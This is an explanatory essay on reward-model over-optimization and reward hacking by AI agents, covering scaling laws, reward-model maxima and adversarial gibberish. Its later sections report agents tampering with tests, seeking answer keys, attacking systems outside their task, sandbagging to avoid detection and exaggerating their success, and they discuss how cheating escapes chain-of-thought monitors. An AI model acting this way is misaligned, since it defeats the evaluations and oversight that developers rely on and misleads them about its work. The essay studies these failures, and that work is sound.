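Unlike those oversight games, many questions of human preference have no agreed answer, such as which of two pictures looks better or which of two replies is more helpful. Developers still routinely train networks to predict people's answers, then train other networks to score well on those predictions. The face analogy can therefore be tested directly on learned preferences.

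### How comparisons become a score

A reward model for text usually starts as a language model with an added output that gives a single number. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain, developers write guidelines for these choices, which often combine several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the scores r(a) and r(b) into a probability:

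P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Because people mostly compare responses that a language model might plausibly write, training hardly constrains the scores of other responses.

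Developers then train a generator to raise the score. A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how it works for images:

1. Generate a group of images from one prompt and score each of them.
2. Subtract the group's average score from each image's score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
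3. Make images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.
4. Apply a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its original version.

The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of outputs is from the original:

KL = average, over the new generator's outputs, of log(new probability / original probability)

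An unchanged generator has a KL of 0. One that draws only from the top 1% of its old outputs makes each of them 100 times as likely as before, so its KL is log 100, or about 4.6. With this penalty, the ideal generator samples its old outputs weighted by the exponential of their score, as a diffusion planner does with plans.

### Image generators tuned to human taste

The generators in the 2022 discussion mostly sampled, with some guidance. Since then, many developers have added a stage of training against a model of human taste. One such model, the LAION aesthetic predictor, scores how attractive a picture is. Others, such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, predict which picture people would prefer for a given description.

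*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced an early method, DDPO. In one test, a generator was trained without a KL penalty to raise ImageReward's score on short prompts such as "a dog on the moon". The aesthetic predictor, which was not used in training, then scored the results. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 queries to ImageReward. The paper calls this significant over-optimization, though not severe or unreasonably fast.

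DRaFT, the method in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), works out how each weight in the generator affects the final score by tracing the calculation back through the whole sampling process. The score has to come from a network, because a person's judgment can't be traced this way. A 2025 survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, reports that DRaFT reached higher scores faster than reinforcement learning did. The DRaFT paper also includes adversarial examples generated from the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse" with "cat" as the target class. The same technique can therefore improve a picture or exploit a recognizer, depending on the score.

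Later work treats decline under heavy tuning as normal. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) tunes a generator mainly on the aesthetic score and checks for over-optimization, in which pictures match their descriptions less well or score lower on other models of human preference, and for loss of diversity, in which the pictures become too much alike. Its comparison pictures from DDPO and DRaFT come from the last saved version of each generator "before significant collapse". This is a fair way to compare the methods at their best, but the printed pictures don't show what happens with further tuning.

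*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that tuning on HPSv2 produced over-saturated images, and attributes this partly to the second step of GRPO. If four images score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, the best one gets an advantage of 1.34, the same as if the scores were 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The generator therefore trains just as hard on a tiny difference that may be noise or a slight bias toward bright colors.

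The proposed remedy compares the images in pairs and rewards each for the share of comparisons it wins. If the program still divides by the group's standard deviation, four images in a clear order get the same advantages as before. The improvement would then have to come from better judgments about close cases. The paper argues that choosing between two similar images is more reliable than giving each an accurate score.

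The other common safeguards are to limit how far training changes the generator and to check the results with a second score. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which brought GRPO to generators that normally add no randomness as they work, compares training with and without a KL penalty, which sets such a limit. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) tunes on the aesthetic score, PickScore or HPSv2 and keeps ImageReward for evaluation. A second network is a useful check, but it can miss mistakes that both networks have learned.

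Over-saturated and repetitive pictures look very different from the static that fooled classifiers. But these generators started from ordinary pictures, and developers usually stopped optimizing them early, so their output doesn't show which of all possible images a taste model would rate highest.

### Curves that rise and then fall

The most careful early measurements come from text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a language model's answers score higher on a reward model. Asking people would have taken a very large number of judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimized answers against a proxy and checked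 them with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

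where α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. They chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table applies the formula with made-up values, α = 1 throughout and β = 0.2 or 0.1.

| Answers compared | KL | Gold score with β = 0.2 | Gold score with β = 0.1 |
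|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 | 2.47 |
| 1 trillion | 26.6 | −0.17 | 2.50 |

With β = 0.2, the best number of answers is about 1,400, and picking from a trillion gives a worse result than taking one at random. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, so a larger model could withstand more optimization. This supports Grace's side, although in their experiments a better reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

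Selection is also a slow way to optimize. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 only doubles d. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so twice as many steps give about twice the d. Training can therefore reach the falling part of the curve with far less computation than selection would need. As KL increases, though, reinforcement learning improves and then spoils the answers more slowly than selection does. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

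Small, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because true quality would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then produce answers that are far too long. The researchers didn't think their language models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

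A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping the training early, though this could depend on the experimental settings. Using a larger language model to write the answers didn't make over-optimization worse, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

They also estimated what developers would gain by retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the language model changes, much as Grace's defender proposed. If developers retrain k times at equal distances, and α and β stay the same each time, the formula for reinforcement learning adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. Retraining would offset some of the decline, but they derived this from the formula and didn't test it.

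Over-optimization also happens without a separate reward model, in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

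### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the task as a choice among many answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the simplest case, where every answer suits every prompt, the argument has three steps:

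1. An answer chosen without regard to quality is average. Changing the choice by a KL of at most K can raise its expected quality by no more than K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The best of 2M answers is, on average, at most σ√(2 · log(1 + 2M)) better than a typical one.
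3. Both limits apply, so the improvement is at most σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2M)}).

With 600 comparisons, the second limit is about 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000 it is about 5.2, so 500 times the data raises the limit by less than 40%. The formula also suggests that once K is larger than about log M, optimizing further can't help and may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to select from up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score achieved. These peaks grew roughly as √(log M), even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

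A network stood in for people in supplying the preferences, and the tests selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model. The result also concerns how good the best answers get, not how bad they become when optimization goes too far. Still, it makes Grace's suggestion that developers could simply use more data look expensive. Under the formula, doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, so a thousand comparisons would become a trillion.

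### The greatest thing ever

All these experiments start from answers that a language model would plausibly give. Christian and colleagues instead looked for a reward model's true maximum, in a case small enough to check every possibility. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token (a word, part of a word or symbol that a language model handles as a unit) as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3 models. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public ranking.

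Some form of "love" came first in eight of the ten, "life" in one and "freedom" in one. The table shows the leading answers from five of the ten, leaving out variants in spelling and capitals.

| Reward model | Highest-scoring answers, in order |
|---|---|
| GRM on Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope |
| GRM on Llama 3.2, 3 billion | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination |
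| GRM on Llama 3, 8 billion | love, a marker for the end of a text, subjective, life, exists |
| Skywork v0.2 on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | life, love, disputed, opinion, imagination |
| ArmoRM on Llama 3, 8 billion | love, happiness, life, possibility, harmony |

("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as your own.)

Most of these answers are good, though a little sentimental. A few are evasive, and the end-of-text marker isn't an answer. "Depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers for both the best thing ever and the worst. More common words also tended to score higher, which Christian and colleagues suggest may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots.

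The models agreed less when the options were more varied. On the website EloEverything, visitors see two items, which can be things, people or ideas, and choose which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices, covering about 7,500 items, and had the reward models rank the same items. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Ignoring ties, the average rank correlations mean that two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a model and the website's visitors agreed on the order about 65% of the time.

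The visitors aren't a representative sample, and "which do you rank higher?" is a vague question. They ranked the universe first and gravity seventh, which may reflect importance more than affection. But some differences between their rankings and the models' are hard to excuse. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Ordinary words for minorities were also among some models' lowest-scoring answers, next to slurs and words for atrocities. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words occur mostly in the rejected responses of the training data, so the models learned to mark down the words themselves.

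### Where the favorites come from

The same developer trained the two smallest models in the table on the same comparisons, yet one ranked "love" first and the other "freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced this difference to the language models that the developer started from. Using 54 versions of the question, they found that reward models built on Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The language models differed in the same way before anyone trained them on preferences.

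Christian and Thompson's team then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and was surprisingly persistent as they added data. It was medium-sized, so it reflects a difference in emphasis rather than opposing moral values.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that when examples don't settle a question, the learner's inductive bias does. The comparisons evidently didn't settle whether love is greater than freedom, so the earlier training did. People disagree about that question too, and both answers fall well inside Grace's region of acceptable human values. The low scores for minorities are more serious, because the training seems to have added a preference that the developers surely didn't intend.

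### Longer answers and gibberish

There are too many possible long answers to check them all, so Christian and colleagues used a search program that improves an answer by swapping tokens. With one of the smaller models, a version of the plain word "LOVE" had scored 4.6. Adding the asterisks that mark bold type raised the score to 9.0. The best longer answer, which scored 9.7, is ungrammatical but recognizably attempts a warm reply. It ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

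Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used a stronger search. They trained a program to find high-scoring text that didn't have to be in any language. Their main target was the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later edition of the benchmark. The text they found consisted of repeated fragments and tokens from different languages.

| Responses to 100 prompts | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
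|---|---|---|
| Answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the first version of the search | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the second version | 43.8 | 100% |

Anyone would choose GPT-5's answer over the gibberish, but by the Bradley–Terry formula, the gibberish's 26-point lead implies that people would do so only about once in 260 billion comparisons.

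This is the closest counterpart in language to the static that classifiers labeled as familiar objects, and it directly supports Soares's remark. Zhang and colleagues found that random tokens score badly, so random tests like those of Kwa and colleagues would have missed the flaw.

But Zhang and colleagues left out the KL penalty and made it easy for the search to leave ordinary language. A developer training a chatbot keeps it close to normal text and would notice if it began to produce gibberish. So chatbots trained against a reward model mostly don't produce the grotesque text that would score highest.

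Developers can also look for such flaws and correct them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to find unusual answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly, then trains the first reward model on those answers. This resembles the adversarial training that gave image classifiers recognizable maxima. But the method depends on the second reward model judging the answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the search covered only readable text.

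### Taste and values

A chatbot trained to maximize a score that is low for minorities might just mention them less often, which wouldn't make its answers look strange the way gibberish does. This failure is closer to the defender's realistic picture of a corpse than to Soares's inhuman face.

The experiments by Gao and Aouad also leave out human error in the comparisons, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, as happens when training rewards misleading answers. With human labelers, true quality could start to fall earlier than the curves predict.

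Preferences about pictures and answers are also much narrower than human values. Someone choosing between two pictures of a wolf can see both and loses nothing by choosing badly. A reward model that ranks "love" first has learned only that people like to hear the word. To use a learned score to judge whole futures, developers would need it to weigh love against freedom and everything else people care about, in situations that nobody has compared.

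## Whether today's capable agents sample or maximize

Companies sell language-model agents that write software, search the web and run other programs for hours at a time, though nobody yet uses a reward model to choose between whole futures. Whether such an agent samples or maximizes can depend on whether you ask how its developers trained it, how it picks its next action, or what goal it pursues. For example, a chess player whose coach praised only wins might choose each move by instinct and play mainly to impress a friend.

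### From predicting text to earning reward

An agent of this kind begins as a language model. Its developers show it an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights to make each next token as probable as possible. For a text of n tokens, training reduces

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gives the second token after seeing the first. To write something, a program samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At this stage the model is a generator, and its samples resemble human writing in the way that StyleGAN's samples resemble photographs. The program can also take the most probable token every time, but that makes each word as typical as possible, not the result as good as possible.

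Reinforcement learning comes next. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) said that it trained the models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the notes a model writes while it works toward an answer. OpenAI said this training teaches the models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. As with image generators, the training makes higher-scoring samples more likely, but no step searches for the highest-scoring attempt possible. Here the score may come from a program that tests code the model writes.

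Training can still end up close to where such a search would. Suppose an agent attempts a programming task honestly 99.9% of the time, and 40% of these attempts solve the task and pass the tests. The other 0.1% of the time, it tampers with the tests, which always makes them pass. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each approach by e raised to its pass rate, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to one.

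| Rounds of training | Attempts that tamper | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 2% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 29% | 57% | 28% |
| 15 | 89% | 93% | 4% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2% |

After 20 rounds, the agent still samples every token, but it behaves almost exactly as a maximizer of the test score would. The pass rate rose steadily over those rounds, so a developer who watched only that rate would have thought the agent was improving.

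This process differs from a direct search in two ways. First, training can't reinforce a trick the agent never tries. If the agent had a one-in-a-trillion chance of tampering on each attempt, a billion attempts would almost certainly include no tampering, but a program that worked out which changes raise the score might still find the trick. Second, the result depends on how often honest attempts pass. If they passed 95% of the time, tampering would make up only about 0.3% of attempts after 20 rounds.

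Agents also mix sampling with search when they pick actions. An agent samples one token at a time, but it can use those tokens to list several plans, compare them and discard all but one. An agent that can test its program at any time may also keep revising it until the tests pass.

### Two forecasts from 2022

One critic in the LessWrong discussion of Grace's essay argued that imitating a distribution of examples wouldn't get a system to human performance, let alone beyond it. To get there, the critic said, developers would have to connect specialized systems by hand or use something like reinforcement learning, which the critic expected to very quickly bring out the failures people had warned about. Grace's defender took the success of image generators that sample as a sign that future systems wouldn't work the way that people concerned about AI risk had assumed.

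Developers did turn to reinforcement learning, as the critic predicted. The defender correctly predicted that capable agents would be developed from a model of ordinary human output, which few people expected in 2009, and that they would not need to search explicitly over all possible plans. The two forecasts conflict mainly over whether the failures would follow.

### Agents that cheat on tests

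Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task didn't intend. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, observed it while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) found that its estimate for this model depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating.

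| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task rules out. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

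METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The lowest could be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Even so, the automatic scores give the model a time horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's usual method does.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. Some looked up solutions online, and others attacked systems that weren't part of the task, including the one they were running on. A language model did the monitoring and may have missed cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

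In one test, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The made-up example of tampering suggests why impossible tasks might lead to cheating. If training rewards cheating most where honest work fails, the agent may learn to cheat mainly when it is stuck.

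*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gathers similar cases from many sources. Joseph Rogero is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that AI is extremely dangerous, but most of the measurements he cites come from elsewhere. In one case, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, at a coding benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer instead of working one out. Finding known answers ruins the benchmark as a test of skill, but a programmer who found an existing fix for a customer's problem would be doing the job well.

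He also describes how Anthropic caught an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, working out which web-search benchmark it was taking and then looking for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

The scores in these cases mostly came from tests or answer keys, not from a network that had learned what people want. The cases show that agents exploit flawed scores, but they don't directly test Grace's claim that learned concepts are accurate. A more relevant case involves a reward model that, according to Rogero, OpenAI trained to favor a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures, so the language models learned to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI then used their answers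 to train new models, and several versions mentioned such creatures excessively.

This is over-optimization of a learned preference, caused by ordinary training and repeated retraining. But the models wrote readable English, only with too many mentions of goblins, whereas a direct search finds gibberish. Training seems to have kept their output close to human writing, while the error in the score showed up as an odd habit. If the habit were flattering people or hiding bad news, the text would be just as readable and the problem much harder to spot.

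### How much of this comes from reinforcement learning

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that language models take shortcuts on science problems because training rewards only a correct final answer. Under such a reward, guessing an answer and checking it always beats giving up, and an answer found by trial and error earns the same reward as a derived one. The paper suggests testing this with controlled changes to the training. If the conjecture is right, developers should penalize bad methods as well as wrong answers.

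Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models with more reinforcement learning tended to hack more. Some models that behaved well on the standard tasks began to hack on harder versions, much as the tampering example would predict. However, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that no one can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on a leading model, because companies keep their training recipes secret. The paper therefore reports experiments that train smaller open models with reinforcement learning, so that researchers can follow the change from the beginning.

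Training without reinforcement learning can also produce such a failure. Rogero gives the example of networks that learned to detect pneumonia from labeled X-rays. They partly learned to recognize which hospital had taken the picture, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The critic's forecast therefore looks right about reinforcement learning, but a system trained without it wouldn't necessarily be safe.

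### How often agents behave as intended

Reports of cheating are a biased sample, because nobody writes a report each time an agent fixes a bug as asked. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, complains that people who worry about alignment tend to count strange AI behavior as evidence for their view without counting good behavior in unfamiliar situations against it. He argues that real use generally covers more situations than training did, so good behavior there is some evidence that the training generalizes. He thinks today's systems handle unfamiliar situations fairly well, though not perfectly.

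Tests with planted loopholes give a more balanced picture because they also record honest successes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games, each with a known way to cheat. Cheating rates varied widely, and a model's tendency to cheat in one setting didn't predict whether it would cheat in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best combination of little cheating and many honest wins. An agent that only maximized its score should cheat wherever it can, so this variation counts against describing the models that way. But some loopholes were harder to find than others, and a model that misses a loophole looks the same as one that declines to use it.

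Agents also do well when there is nothing to exploit. In a small grid game where the reward and safe behavior coincide, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports average scores between 43.7 and 46.0 for four language models. The best possible score is roughly 45.

It isn't clear whether cheating gets more common as models improve. AISI found no clear trend, and concluded that the details of training matter a good deal. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third in which they hacked less. He also cites Transluce, a research organization that studied real coding sessions and found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

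Low rates of misbehavior would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. If later models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

### What the agents are after

An agent can earn a high score without aiming for one, but some agents do seem to reason about their graders. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned aloud about graders in 30–32% of runs and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one run, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

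Another case they cite fits score maximizing less well. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is more worrying than plain cheating, but a system that simply picks the highest-scoring output wouldn't do it.

Asking the models doesn't settle what they want. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their chains of thought don't always settle it either. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there, and sometimes considered whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway. Earlier work by METR (2025) was more encouraging. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the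 chain of thought almost always gave an automated monitor enough information to notice. Both findings could be true if many cheats take too little reasoning to show up in the chain of thought.

Rogero describes an Anthropic result in which models that learned to hack their rewards during training also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. The researchers reduced this effect through inoculation prompting, which meant telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable, so they could hack while following instructions. Nobody fully understands why the technique works, and it has gaps, but it suggests that the same rewarded behavior can leave a model with different dispositions depending on how it interpreted the behavior.

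A learned value function can be accurate and still have little to do with what an agent pursues. The agent might aim to finish the task, please the grader or avoid detection, or it might have habits that no single goal describes.

### How exact a safe motive has to be

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces a tangle of alien drives that happen to earn reward. They think a much more capable system with such drives would pursue a future that is worthless to people.

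In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explained that the book doesn't rely heavily on the old claim that value is fragile, because current methods are too poor to produce a near miss. His main worry was no longer a system with every human value except one or two. He expected some parts of the goal to be roughly right on the training data but to have a maximum elsewhere that is far from what developers hoped for. Soares's remark about faces makes a similar point.

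Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave almost nothing of value. He denies that developers need to build a system that people could trust to optimize the whole future. They need systems that follow instructions safely, which means above all that the systems refuse to seize power or resist correction when they have the chance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

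1. A motive such as honesty can apply to actions instead of outcomes. An honest agent asks whether this statement is a lie, not which plan would minimize the number of lies in the world.
2. Such a motive works like a filter. The agent rejects dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, so it never looks for the most honest action possible.
3. A filter only has to sort correctly the cases that the agent actually meets. An agent that cares about "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty, may still reject every dangerous lie that matters in practice.
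4. Even if the agent did look for the most "schmonest" action, that action probably wouldn't involve taking over the world. Power is useful for almost any long-term outcome, but not for making a single action honest.

Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognizing cats in new photographs and making the most cat-like image. Image classifiers recognize cats reliably enough for many uses, though an adversary can fool them. He also asked current image models for a maximally cat-like picture and got quite reasonable cats. So Soares's test of asking for the "faciest possible thing", taken literally, may no longer give a strange result. But Carlsmith leans toward searching for the input that a network scores highest as the better test, because a network may not be able to produce that input on request, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

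Soares and Yudkowsky answer the comparison with classifiers by arguing that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it is smarter and has more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might increase a system's abilities while it has no chance to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level. That would make the final step to situations where it could do serious harm smaller, but developers would have to know which situations are harmless, and a system that is only pretending to be safe could pass the tests.

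He acknowledges that filters have a further problem when people want agents to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, because a filter can block plans that would serve the goal. The agent may then find a harmful plan that the filter doesn't cover, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbor. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one in 1,000 plans for gaining power. An agent that happens to generate five such plans has about a 0.5% chance of finding one that passes, while an agent that generates 5,000 has a 99% chance. A stricter filter helps, but one that is too strict makes the agent useless.

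Carlsmith thinks relying on superintelligent systems with alien drives would be extremely dangerous. He mainly hopes that less capable systems can follow instructions well enough to help find a better method.

### A softer search and a larger target

An agent that optimizes less hard can work with a less accurate score. Quantilizers are one way to limit the search, but comparing fewer plans also lets an agent use a less accurate score. In the earlier example, ordinary plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every flawed plan outscores them all. Suppose people will accept at most a 1% chance that the agent picks a flawed plan.

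| Plans compared | Flawed plans people can tolerate | Average worth of the best ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.85 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of plans searched requires flaws to be ten times rarer, but improves the best ordinary plan by less than the previous increase did. Searching 1,000 plans instead of 10,000 lowers the value of the best ordinary plan by about 16% and allows flaws to be ten times more common, which would be an excellent trade for many purposes.

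Comparing only a few plans works poorly when a task needs an exceptional one. If the plan must be worth at least 3.5, an agent that compares 10 ordinary plans finds one about 0.2% of the time, and an agent that compares 10,000 finds one about 90% of the time. The tasks for which people most want superhuman help may need such exceptional plans. Developers of today's agents also can't directly set the number of plans compared. They decide how much reinforcement learning to do and how long an agent may work, and they have a commercial reason to increase both as long as scores keep rising.
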